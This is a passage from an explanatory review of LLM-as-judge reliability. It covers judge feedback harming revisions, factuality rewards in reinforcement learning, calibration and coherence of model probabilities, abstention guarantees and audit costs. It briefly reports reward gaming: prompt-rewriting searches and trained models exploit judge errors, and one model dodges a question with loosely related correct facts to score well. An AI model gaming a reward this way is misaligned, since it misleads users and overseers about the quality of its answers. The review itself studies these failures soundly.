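Advice from the uninformed judge left the responses 17 points worse than no advice. The model fixed about as many requirements with the advice (90) as without it (98). But with the advice it broke 331 requirements that it had already met, compared with 56 when it was told only to revise. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the other 146 were side effects of changes made for other reasons.

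On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell with each round, from 85.1% to 73.1% after one, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. When the judge could see the instruction, the share rose by 4.8 points in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third.

The uninformed judge caused no clear loss on the arithmetic test, where the three-point fall could be chance. Simply telling the model to revise did much more damage on that test, making 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a writer can recheck a requirement by rereading the instruction, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation. On the factual questions, the uninformed judge did no measurable harm beyond what the request to revise caused.

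Few real judges know as little about the task as the one in the main test. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and wording, as if those were in separate instructions from the developer. When the model acted on this judge's reports, the share of requirements it met still fell by 8 percentage points. Making the model act only on the most severe complaint reduced the harm from a fully uninformed judge by about 60%.

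The results also depended on the judge, which in the main tests was one of Google's Gemini models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced it, uninformed reports again lowered all three scores, though the loss on arithmetic was again small enough to be due to chance. Informed reports raised the scores by 7.1 points on the instructions, 15.7 on the factual questions and 5.7 on arithmetic. Access to the material was therefore necessary for a clear benefit in these tests, but a judge with access could still give poor advice.

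### Training on the judge's score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge program scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the judge's errors favour one kind of answer, the model will learn to produce that kind. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a similar effect in systems that rewrite their own prompts, where the search for higher scores exploited the judge's errors instead of averaging them out.

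In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support. The basic reward is F / (T + 1), where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number the search supports. An answer with 10 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.91, while one with 40 out of 50 scores only 0.78, so a short, safe answer can score higher than one with four times as many supported claims.

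An answer can also score well by avoiding the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the model said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

To discourage such answers, Chen and colleagues added two terms to the reward:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's, otherwise 0).

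The second term rewards detail and the third rewards relevance and general quality, and the weights λ and μ set how much each counts. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, which was not used in training, chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
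| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

With the first two rewards, the factual scores rose while the answers became less useful. Rewarding detail as well produced more true statements, but many had little to do with the question. The relevance term fixed most of this but slightly reduced factual support.

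In these runs, answers became less detailed when the researchers trained the model to imitate whichever of ten answers had the highest share of supported claims. The number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Rewarding support alone in a later stage did not make answers less detailed.

The remedy relies on a second model judge, which may have its own biases. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore both to supply the reward and to measure the improvement, although they ran it with different models each time. No people checked the answers, so some of the 23-point gain in factual support may reflect habits that score well on VeriScore.

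Later work has tried other rewards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts, so an answer loses marks for omitting facts as well as for getting them wrong. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with two earlier ones, a reward much like that of Chen and colleagues and a yes-or-no reward that relies on retrieved evidence. A yes-or-no reward gives no extra credit for padding, but if it requires every claim in a long answer to pass, a few false alarms can keep a good answer from being rewarded.

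### From one agent to the next

Errors can also spread when one model's output becomes another's input. Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of a retrieval error by giving two models 500 factual questions with different background material. They scored the responses against known answers, without a model judge.

| Material supplied | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 44.6% |
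| Material for another question | 20.0% | 20.4% |
| Half of the right material | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| All of the right material | 92.6% | 94.8% |

The wrong material more than halved the stronger model's accuracy, leaving it no better than the weaker one. Greater knowledge may therefore not protect a model against bad input from an earlier step.

Other errors do not spread. In the corrected trip-planning study by Rodrigues, agents that read another agent's wrong destination usually pointed out the mistake, and sharing messages did not measurably increase the agents' own errors.

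Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, report that errors can shrink as answers pass from one model to the next. They ran 500 chains of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, in which each model received the original question and all the earlier answers. In chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

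That score is computed automatically from a model's verdicts and a measure of how closely each claim resembles a list of reference facts. It can therefore fall when a later agent words its claims more like the reference facts without correcting anything. Jamshidi and colleagues measured factual accuracy separately, and it fell from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents may have removed some true claims along with the doubtful ones.

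## Do the probabilities mean what they say?

A wrong verdict does less damage if it comes with a reliable probability. A program could then act on a claim with a 99% chance of being supported and send one with a 55% chance to a person. But different ways of getting this probability from a model can give different numbers for the same claim.

### Four ways to get a number

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it to write one. The model generates this number like any other text, so nothing guarantees that it matches the process that produced the verdict. Written probabilities also tend to be coarse. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B for 960 probabilities and got only eight different values, with 0.95 and 0.05 making up 70% of the answers.

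Users who can see a model's internal numbers can instead read the probability that its next word is "yes". If "yes" has 60% and "no" has 20%, they rescale the two to sum to 1, which gives 0.75 for "yes". This result depends partly on phrasing, because it measures how likely the model is to write a particular word. The remaining 20% may belong to other words, such as "Supported" or "The". In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) found that one small model put only 1.1% of its probability on the permitted answers, so rescaling ignored the other 98.9%. If a model reasons before it answers, the next word is often nearly certain, because the model has already reached its verdict.

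Running a judge 20 times and counting the verdicts gives a probability estimate without access to the judge's internal numbers. If 18 runs return "supported", the estimate is 90%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. But counting measures how stable the verdict is, not how likely it is to be right. If the evidence makes a claim 60% likely, a judge that weighs the evidence the same way every time will answer "supported" in all 20 runs, and the estimate will be 100%.

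A decision model such as Jev returns the probability directly. Its developer trained it to make calibrated decisions, but the training may not have worked. Its answers also vary a little, differing by 0.012 on average when Li and colleagues sent it the same requests twice.

The first two methods can err in opposite directions even with the same model. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a statement was true and, separately, whether its negation was true. The two probabilities should sum to 1. Over 480 such pairs, their sum averaged 0.74 when they were read from the next word and 1.05 when the model wrote them down. The probability a user gets therefore depends partly on how they ask for it.

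### Variation between samples

One can also apply counting to the model that wrote the text. In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales had GPT-3 write biographies, generated more biographies of each person from the same prompt, and checked each sentence of the original against the new versions. The method assumes that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned, while details it invents tend to change between versions. It needs no outside source to check against and no access to the model's internal numbers.

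Simple comparisons of wording have trouble with paraphrase, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" look like different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. They sample several answers and put two in the same group if each implies the other. The *semantic entropy* is then

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

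where p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the probability, which can be estimated by counting answers. If ten answers about when a bridge opened split seven, two and one between three years, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten give the same year, it is zero. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for ordinary entropy, which counts paraphrases as different answers.

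Neither method can detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If the training text usually gives the wrong year for the bridge, all ten answers may give that year. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong. A model asked to name a French river might give ten different correct answers.

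Repeated runs of a judge have the same weakness. Yang, Hou and Yang found that they mostly repeat one another's errors, so agreement between runs is a poor reason to skip checking a claim, though variation between them is a good reason to check it.

### The calibration record

Early results on calibration were encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models could also estimate the probability that their own answers were true. Training on human preferences made the next-word probabilities less accurate, but a simple rescaling corrected much of this.

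Chat models have that kind of training, so *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) tested asking them for a number instead. The probabilities that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude wrote were usually better calibrated than the models' next-word probabilities, often with half the calibration error. But *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that models asked for a number were usually overconfident, and most of the numbers they gave were between 80% and 100%. Stronger models did better, but their confidence was still a weak guide to which answers were wrong.

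These studies mostly asked models about their own answers. Recent tests of models judging other models' answers suggest that even a judge's most confident verdicts contain many errors. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four small open models as judges of answers to factual questions, without giving them a reference answer. Keeping errors among the accepted verdicts below 5% required discarding at least 79% of the verdicts in every combination of judge, answer-writing model and question set, and often nearly all of them, even though uncertain judges could search the web. Larger judges may do better.

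Decision models can give biased probabilities too. Each of the 160 items in *Beyond Calibration* had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied, so the probabilities of the three labels should have averaged one third. When Jev answered a separate yes-or-no question about each label, its probabilities averaged 0.38. That bias is modest, but an average can hide larger errors in both directions, as it did in Jev's pooled results on alignment failures.

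#### A calibrated judge meets a better writer

A well-calibrated judge can become miscalibrated when errors become rarer. Suppose a judge gives each claim one of three probabilities of being unsupported, and all three are exactly right for a writer with 200 unsupported claims in 1,000. The same judge then checks a better writer, who has only 20 unsupported claims in 1,000. A supported claim is still as likely as before to be rated 0.80, and so is an unsupported one. The table gives the expected numbers.

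| Stated chance of being unsupported | First writer: claims | Of these, unsupported | Better writer: claims | Of these, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 150 | 120 (80%) | 49 | 12 (25%) |
| 0.30 | 150 | 45 (30%) | 133 | 4.5 (3%) |
| 0.05 | 700 | 35 (5%) | 818 | 3.5 (0.4%) |

The expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.10, and the judge's probabilities now imply that 12% of claims are unsupported when only 2% are. The judge still ranks the claims correctly, with those rated 0.80 the most likely to be unsupported.

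Bayes' rule can correct the probabilities if the new error rate is known. The odds that a claim is unsupported were 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for the first writer and are 0.02/0.98 = 0.020 for the better one, so the odds implied by each stated probability must be multiplied by 0.082. A stated probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, which become 0.33 to 1, or a probability of 0.25. But estimating the new error rate usually requires human labels, and the correction fails if the better writer's mistakes are also harder to spot.

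### Do related probabilities fit together?

Suppose a judge gives a claim a 70% chance of being supported and a 60% chance of not being supported. We can tell without checking the claim that at least one of these numbers is wrong. Someone who treated them as fair prices would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is supported, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it is not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer would always lose 30 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. Probabilities are *coherent*, meaning they obey the rules of probability, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

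Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. None was coherent, though the larger models came closer. The errors resembled those people make, and Zhu and Griffiths suggest an explanation that also works for people. A model may answer as if it had imagined N cases and mixed in a prior belief worth 2β more, half of them "yes" and half "no". If its underlying probability is θ, its average answer is then

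(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β),

which is closer to one half than θ is. Take N = 8 and β = 1, and suppose that the underlying probability is 0.3 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain, and 0.5 for rain or cold. The first two add up to the third, as they should. The answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the first two now add up to 0.60. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit a rival one in which random noise distorts the imagined cases.

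#### Bets against forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, scored incoherence by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. For an event given probability p and its negation given probability q, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.01, the threshold for failing the check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.10 away from summing to 1, but they give a profit of 0.057, because errors near 0 or 1 are more serious. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on 58% of questions from prediction sites and 52% of those based on news articles. It failed about as often when the second question paraphrased the first.

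More coherent forecasters were also more accurate, partly because stronger models do better on both. The most informative of the ten checks concerned conditional probabilities. Results on it had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on the news questions, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for the negation check. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profits, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not reliably more accurate.

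A larger test, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, September 2026), reached similar conclusions. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall within various ranges. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjacent ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. A bettor who staked a third of a unit on each of the three forecasts could guarantee a profit of 0.011 units. Changing each forecast by 0.011 is also the smallest adjustment to all three that would make them consistent.

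The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, almost a hundredfold difference. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, so more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but large differences in coherence came with only small differences in accuracy. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase a model's incoherence tenfold.

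#### Supported, contradicted or neither

*Beyond Calibration* comes closest to an auditor's work. Of its 160 items, 100 were language-inference questions that pair a premise with a second statement, like those Kohli gave to nine judges. The other 60 concerned the conclusions of medical studies. Li and colleagues asked about each of the three labels directly and in negated form, and also asked for a choice among them.

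| Average distance from a sum of 1 | Statement and its negation |
|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probability | 0.122 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, next-word probability | 0.293 |

With next-word probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. It gave "yes" an average probability of 0.11 when asked whether the second statement followed from the premise, but only 0.42 when asked whether it did *not* follow. An auditor's verdict could therefore depend on whether the instructions ask it to look for support or for a lack of support.

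Jev was more coherent, and its errors were concentrated on uncertain cases. But when it was asked about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. They also differed by an average of 0.09 from those it gave when choosing among the labels, so a cutoff tuned on one kind of question may not suit the other.

#### Coherence without accuracy

If a model's answers are incoherent, its internal activity might still contain better probabilities. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for them in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*. They asked Google's Gemma 2 9B about dice, where the true probabilities are known, and recorded its internal representation of each question. A second network, which never saw the true probabilities, learned to compress each representation into ten numbers and rebuild it from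 them. They also trained it so that flipping the sign of the first number would produce the representation of the opposite event. That number then behaves like the logarithm of the odds, since flipping the sign of the log odds turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.2.

| On 480 new dice events | Average distance from a sum of 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Written probabilities | 0.137 | 0.093 |
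| Recovered from internal activity | 0.038 | 0.101 |
| Written probabilities, rescaled in pairs | 0.002 | 0.101 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent but no more accurate. Dividing each written probability by the sum of its pair (so 0.7 and 0.6 become 0.54 and 0.46) did just as well. Making the probabilities coherent evidently added little or no information about the dice.

Incoherence shows that a set of probabilities contains an error, but a coherent set can still be wrong, because coherence only restricts how probabilities relate to one another. A judge that gives every claim a 99% chance of being supported and a 1% chance of not being supported passes the negation test perfectly, even if half the claims are false. Andrews and Sarkar's example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is also coherent.

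### A thousand small worlds

Measuring the error in a single probability requires knowing the correct one, but a real claim seldom has a known probability and only turns out true or false. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li therefore built 1,000 imaginary worlds in which the correct probability can be calculated exactly. Each world has a population divided into four groups, with a stated size for each group and a stated chance that it would produce the observed evidence, such as a sensor reading. The probability that the evidence came from a given group is that group's size times its chance, divided by the sum of these products for all four groups.

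In one world, the groups have 67, 85, 9 and 79 members, and their chances of producing the reading are 1/2, 9/10, 1 and 1/2. Multiplying each group's size by its chance gives 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5, which add up to 158.5. The first two products add up to 110, so the probability that the object comes from one of the first two groups is 110/158.5, or 0.694.

Jev gave this event a probability of 0.84 when asked a yes-or-no question and 0.97 when asked to choose between two options. Suppose a user acts on this number, and a wrong answer means a loss of 1 while declining to answer means a loss of 0.10, so that answering is worthwhile only at 0.90 or above. A user who asks the yes-or-no question declines and loses 0.10, while one who offers two options answers "yes" and loses 0.306 on average. Chen and Li chose this example after seeing the results, but changing the format changed Jev's decision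 in 32.8% of the worlds.

They also tested Kev, a small open decision model, and two versions of Qwen3.5-4B, one of which had not been trained to follow instructions. For the Qwen models, they used next-word probabilities.

| | Jev | Kev | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B without further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between the two formats | 0.194 | 0.063 | 0.113 | 0.214 |
| Event and its negation: distance from a sum of 1 | 0.093 | 0.506 | 0.800 | 0.116 |
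| Decisions changed by the format | 32.8% | 14.9% | 34.2% | 0% |
| Average cost, yes-or-no format | 0.097 | 0.167 | 0.254 | 0.100 |
| Average cost, two-option format | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.233 | 0.100 |

The last model's decisions never changed because its probabilities never reached 0.90, so the user would always decline. Declining gives a loss of 0.10 each time. Only Jev in the yes-or-no format did better, and only slightly. Perfect probabilities would have given a loss of 0.081. On this task, ignoring the models was nearly always at least as good as acting on their probabilities.

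Agreement between formats was a poor guide to accuracy. Kev's two answers were much closer together than Jev's but further from the truth, with an average error of 0.294 against 0.186. In the example, Jev's answers were too high by 0.146 and 0.276, an average of 0.211. The 0.130 gap between them shows only that the average error was at least 0.065, half the gap, because the truth could have been anywhere between the two answers. Across the four models, disagreement between formats revealed 11% to 52% of the average error.

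Averaging the two answers doesn't always help either. It gives a better expected Brier score than picking one of them at random whenever they differ. But the average of 0.84 and 0.97 is 0.905, just above the cutoff, so the user would answer "yes" and incur a loss of 0.306, compared with 0.203 for picking an answer at random. Over all the worlds, averaging gave Jev a lower loss than picking at random, but a slightly higher one than using the yes-or-no format alone.

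Calibration scores would have hidden much of this. When Chen and Li grouped Kev's answers to the full question, which covered all the categories, its confidence differed from the correct probabilities by only 0.062 on average, because overestimates and underestimates within a group cancelled. Yet in a typical world, Kev had placed 23.5% of its probability on the wrong categories.

These worlds are essentially arithmetic problems, and the models had to answer without working them out. Chen and Li tried letting a small model reason, but it never finished within the limit of 160 tokens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports that models generally break Bayes' rule when updating their probabilities, but that modern reasoning models can calculate the exact answer when the problem supplies the necessary numbers. If they can run code, they can also closely approximate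 answers that have no exact formula. An auditor seldom has the necessary numbers. It has to estimate, for example, the chance that a newspaper would print a sentence if it were false, and correct arithmetic won't fix a bad estimate of that chance.

### Stated probabilities and choices

The probability a model states might also fail to match how it acts. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same facts and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They used four medical tasks and four models: GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

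If a model's stated probability reflects everything it has worked out about a patient, its diagnosis should add no further information. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 40% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first group. If heart disease turns out to be more common in the first group, the diagnoses contained information that the 40% left out. This test doesn't require knowing how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

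In all 16 combinations of model and task, the models' choices contained information that their stated probabilities lacked, even after Yamin and colleagues recalibrated those probabilities, though the amount was usually small. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama, but by only 5% to 6% for the other three models. The models generally made more diagnoses when they stated higher probabilities, and only Llama, on one task, clearly broke this pattern. For the stronger models, a stated probability is therefore an incomplete but useful guide to behaviour.

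A model that consistently misreported its real estimate could still pass these tests. The results suggest that someone who needs a decision from a model judge should test its decisions directly, because its probabilities may not predict them exactly.

### Answering, searching or abstaining

Unreliable probabilities can still be useful if they put claims in roughly the right order. The user can then accept only the most confident verdicts and measure on labelled cases how often those are wrong. Badshah and colleagues use this idea to promise a maximum error rate. Their judge first gives a verdict based on what it learned in training. If its uncertainty, calculated from the next-word probabilities of its verdict, is above a threshold, it reads the top three results of a web search and tries again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains.

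The method chooses the thresholds using labelled cases. Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 5%, and a pair of thresholds accepts 500 verdicts, of which 15 are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be higher. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, gives the highest true error rate at which 15 or fewer errors would still occur 5% of the time. Here it is about 4.6%, so the thresholds pass. With 20 errors it would be about 5.8%, and they would fail. Even a pair that makes no errors must accept at least 59 verdicts to pass at a 5% target. Among the pairs that pass, the method picks the one that accepts the most verdicts.

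In the main experiments, the average error rate on new questions stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, writer and question set. Meeting the target required abstaining on some questions. The table shows the share of verdicts accepted when Qwen3-14B judged answers from the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

| Question set | 10% target | 15% target | 20% target | 20% target, no search |
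|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 46% | 85% | 100% | 84% |
| PopQA | 4% | 31% | 77% | 15% |
| HotpotQA | 7% | 31% | 53% | 24% |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 23% | 51% | 12% |

Searching helped a great deal, but when no more than one accepted verdict in ten could be wrong, the judge still abstained on over 90% of answers in three of the four sets. A guarantee can also hold without being very informative. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar used a related method to turn a judge's score for a summary into a set of scores guaranteed to include the right one with a chosen probability. For consistency with the source, rated from 1 to 5, these sets contained on average about 4.9 of the five possible scores.

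#### What the guarantee assumes

The promise of Badshah and colleagues holds only if:

- **The labels are right.** In the main experiments, another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced them by comparing each answer with a reference. The guarantee therefore limits disagreement with that model, which may make mistakes of its own.
- **The thresholds are fixed in advance.** The proof covers one pair of thresholds, but the method tries many on the same labelled cases and keeps the best, which favours lucky ones. A stricter version corrects for this.
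- **Search results stay equally useful.** Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches on two question sets about three months later. By then many of the top results had changed, but the error rates stayed below the targets.
- **New cases resemble the labelled ones.** They must be independent draws from the same distribution, which a new writer or subject can change.

A judge that meets an error target for one writer can miss it for another. Suppose the judge with three probabilities abstains on claims rated 0.30, flags those rated 0.80 and passes those rated 0.05. For the first writer, it gives 850 verdicts, of which 30 are false alarms and 35 are missed errors. Its error rate is 7.6%, with an upper bound a little over 9%, so it meets a 10% target. If the next writer is worse and half the claims are unsupported, the error rate rises to about 13%, which is above the target.

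For the better writer, the error rate falls to 4.6%, well within the target, but 37 of the 49 flags are now false alarms. The overall rate stays low because nearly all the accepted verdicts are passes, and nearly all the passes are right. A user who acts on flags, for instance by deleting the flagged sentences, would need a separate guarantee for the flags.

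## What do decomposition and repeated queries cost, and what do they buy?

Splitting a text into claims, adding judges and running each judge several times all multiply the number of queries. Together they can make an audit cost hundreds of times as much as a single reading by one model. The extra queries are worth the money only if they add information, and often they mostly repeat the first result.

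### Building the bill

The number of verdicts in an audit is

verdicts = answers × claims per answer × judges × repeats.

Suppose a developer audits 1,000 answers of 25 claims each with three judges, and runs each judge five times. That takes 1,000 × 25 × 3 × 5 = 375,000 verdicts. Splitting and retrieval come on top, so the full bill is

cost = answers × splitting cost + answers × claims × retrieval cost + verdicts × cost per verdict.

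At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens read, if each answer has an 8,000-token source and the judge rereads it for every verdict, a verdict costs 0.8 cents and the audit costs $3,000. If a single judge read each source once and checked all 25 of an answer's claims together, the audit would cost $8.

Almost all of the $3,000 goes to rereading the same 1,000 sources. *Batching* avoids much of this by putting all the claims about a source into one query. *Caching* keeps the queries separate but makes them cheaper, because the provider stores the source after the first reading and charges less to reuse it. Suppose stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, and the provider charges full price for each source only once for each of the three judges.

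| Arrangement | Readings of each source | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Separate query for every verdict | 375 | $3,000 |
| The same, with caching | 3 at full price, 372 at a tenth | $322 |
| All 25 claims in one query | 15 | $120 |
| The same, with caching | 3 at full price, 12 at a tenth | $34 |
| One judge, one run, all claims in one query | 1 | $8 |

The table leaves out the cost of the judges' output. If a judge writes 200 tokens of reasoning about each claim, at $5 per million, 375,000 verdicts add $375 to each of the first four rows, and neither batching nor caching reduces that cost. Splitting the answers into claims adds only $3 at the same prices, if the model reads 500 tokens and writes 500 for each answer.

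Retrieval makes batching harder because different claims need different passages. In *MiniCheck*'s example, a *FActScore* biography of about 130 words has 26 to 41 claims with five passages each, so comparing one claim with one passage at a time takes 130 to 205 checks. If a judge instead read all five passages for each claim together, at 256 tokens per passage, the 375,000 verdicts would cost $480.

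Limited evidence suggests that batching need not make a judge less accurate, even though the judge's opinion of one claim may affect its opinion of the next. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find factual errors in peer reviewers' comments by checking them against the papers under review. It scored each system by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen faulty comment as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would score 50%. On reviews of language-processing papers, GPT-5.5 without reasoning scored 49% when it read the paper afresh for every comment, and 68% when it received all the comments in a review at once, which cost less than a sixth as much. The paper does not establish why, but a model that sees the comments side by side may score them on a more consistent scale.

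### Running one judge again

A majority vote over repeated runs of one judge makes a correct verdict more likely on claims the judge usually gets right, and a wrong verdict more likely on claims it usually gets wrong.

Here is an imaginary judge whose runs are independent and whose reliability varies from claim to claim.

| Number of claims | Right in a single run | Right by majority of five |
|---|---|---|
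| 80 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 70% | 84% |
| 10 | 30% | 16% |
| All 100 | 86% | 90% |

Four extra runs raise accuracy by four points. A thousand more would add almost nothing, because the judge would then get the first 90 claims right and the last ten wrong every time. The user can reduce the number of runs by stopping as soon as three agree, which takes 3.2 runs on average for the 80 easy claims.

The effect of repeating a query depends on the judge and the material. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict, but the average was 2.9% on 14 of the pairs and 23.6% on the other 15. A majority of three runs matched the 50-run majority about 90% of the time, and matching it 95% of the time took 11 runs.

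These figures measure stability rather than accuracy, since the 50-run majority may itself be wrong. They probably also overstate the effect of chance, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, and a judge that favours whichever answer comes first would change its verdict for that reason alone. Making the models' output less random by setting their temperature to zero reduced the rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in five of 20 cases, an effect that repeated runs with the same wording can't reveal.

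Norman and colleagues repeatedly ran a wider range of judges, which were steadier. For 13 of the models, a single run gave the same verdict as the majority on 96% to 99.5% of MT-Bench items and 92% to 99% of JudgeBench items. With judges like these, taking the majority of five runs costs several times as much as one run and changes very few verdicts.

#### Requiring every run to object

A user whose main problem is false alarms can flag a text only if every run flags it. The imaginary judge catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. If its runs were independent, requiring all three runs to flag a claim would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 51%. If every run gave the same answer, neither rate would change.

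MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools millions of teachers use, adopted this rule after false alarms had overwhelmed its analysts. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 automatic judges, each looking for one kind of fault, such as flattery or a false statement. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures that the judges had reported over six months and confirmed 6% of them. A supplier's upgrade to one judge's underlying model had also cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not changed.

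The team made three changes. It required up to five runs of the same judge to agree before flagging, chose a model separately for each judge, and rewrote the instructions to reserve a "fail" for clear and serious faults. Under the old instructions on flattery, for example, the judge had to fail any reply with three phrases of praise close together, even if it also contained useful corrections.

| On 2,482 test cases | Before | After |
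|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the instructions. Increasing only the number of runs, from one to three, reduced flags from three of the judges by about 40% on average. The remaining 60% appeared in every run, so they were not random noise. Five of the 21 judges still use a single run, and one of these went from flagging 11.3% of cases to none.

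The before-and-after comparison makes the new system look somewhat better than it is. Rohlfs and colleagues tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases, and they checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. The new judges caught all 570 cases in a set of deliberately obvious failures, but that is little evidence of how many moderate failures they now miss, and a rule that requires unanimity is likely to miss more of those.

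Requiring unanimity takes far fewer queries than a majority vote, because the judge can stop as soon as one run passes the claim. If a fifth of claims are unsupported, the imaginary judge with a limit of three runs would need about 1.4 queries per claim if its runs were independent and about 1.5 if they always agreed.

### Smaller readers

In 2024, *MiniCheck* showed that a small model with 770 million parameters could match GPT-4 at checking claims against documents for about 1/400 of the cost. To create training examples, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim that supported the fact only in combination, then worked them into a document. Removing one of the two sentences produced a second document that no longer supported the claim. Training on about 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing dataset taught the small model to check several facts in a sentence at once,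 so it did not need a separate step to split the sentence into facts.

A more recent design keeps the splitting but simplifies the checking. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, have a language model split the answer, then pass each claim to a classifier of 435 million parameters. The classifier reads a claim and a passage together in a single pass, and returns the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. To find evidence at any scale, the system cuts the source into one, two, four, eight and sixteen pieces and compares the claim with all 31. The claim's score is

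score = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction.

A score of zero or below on any claim flags the whole answer.

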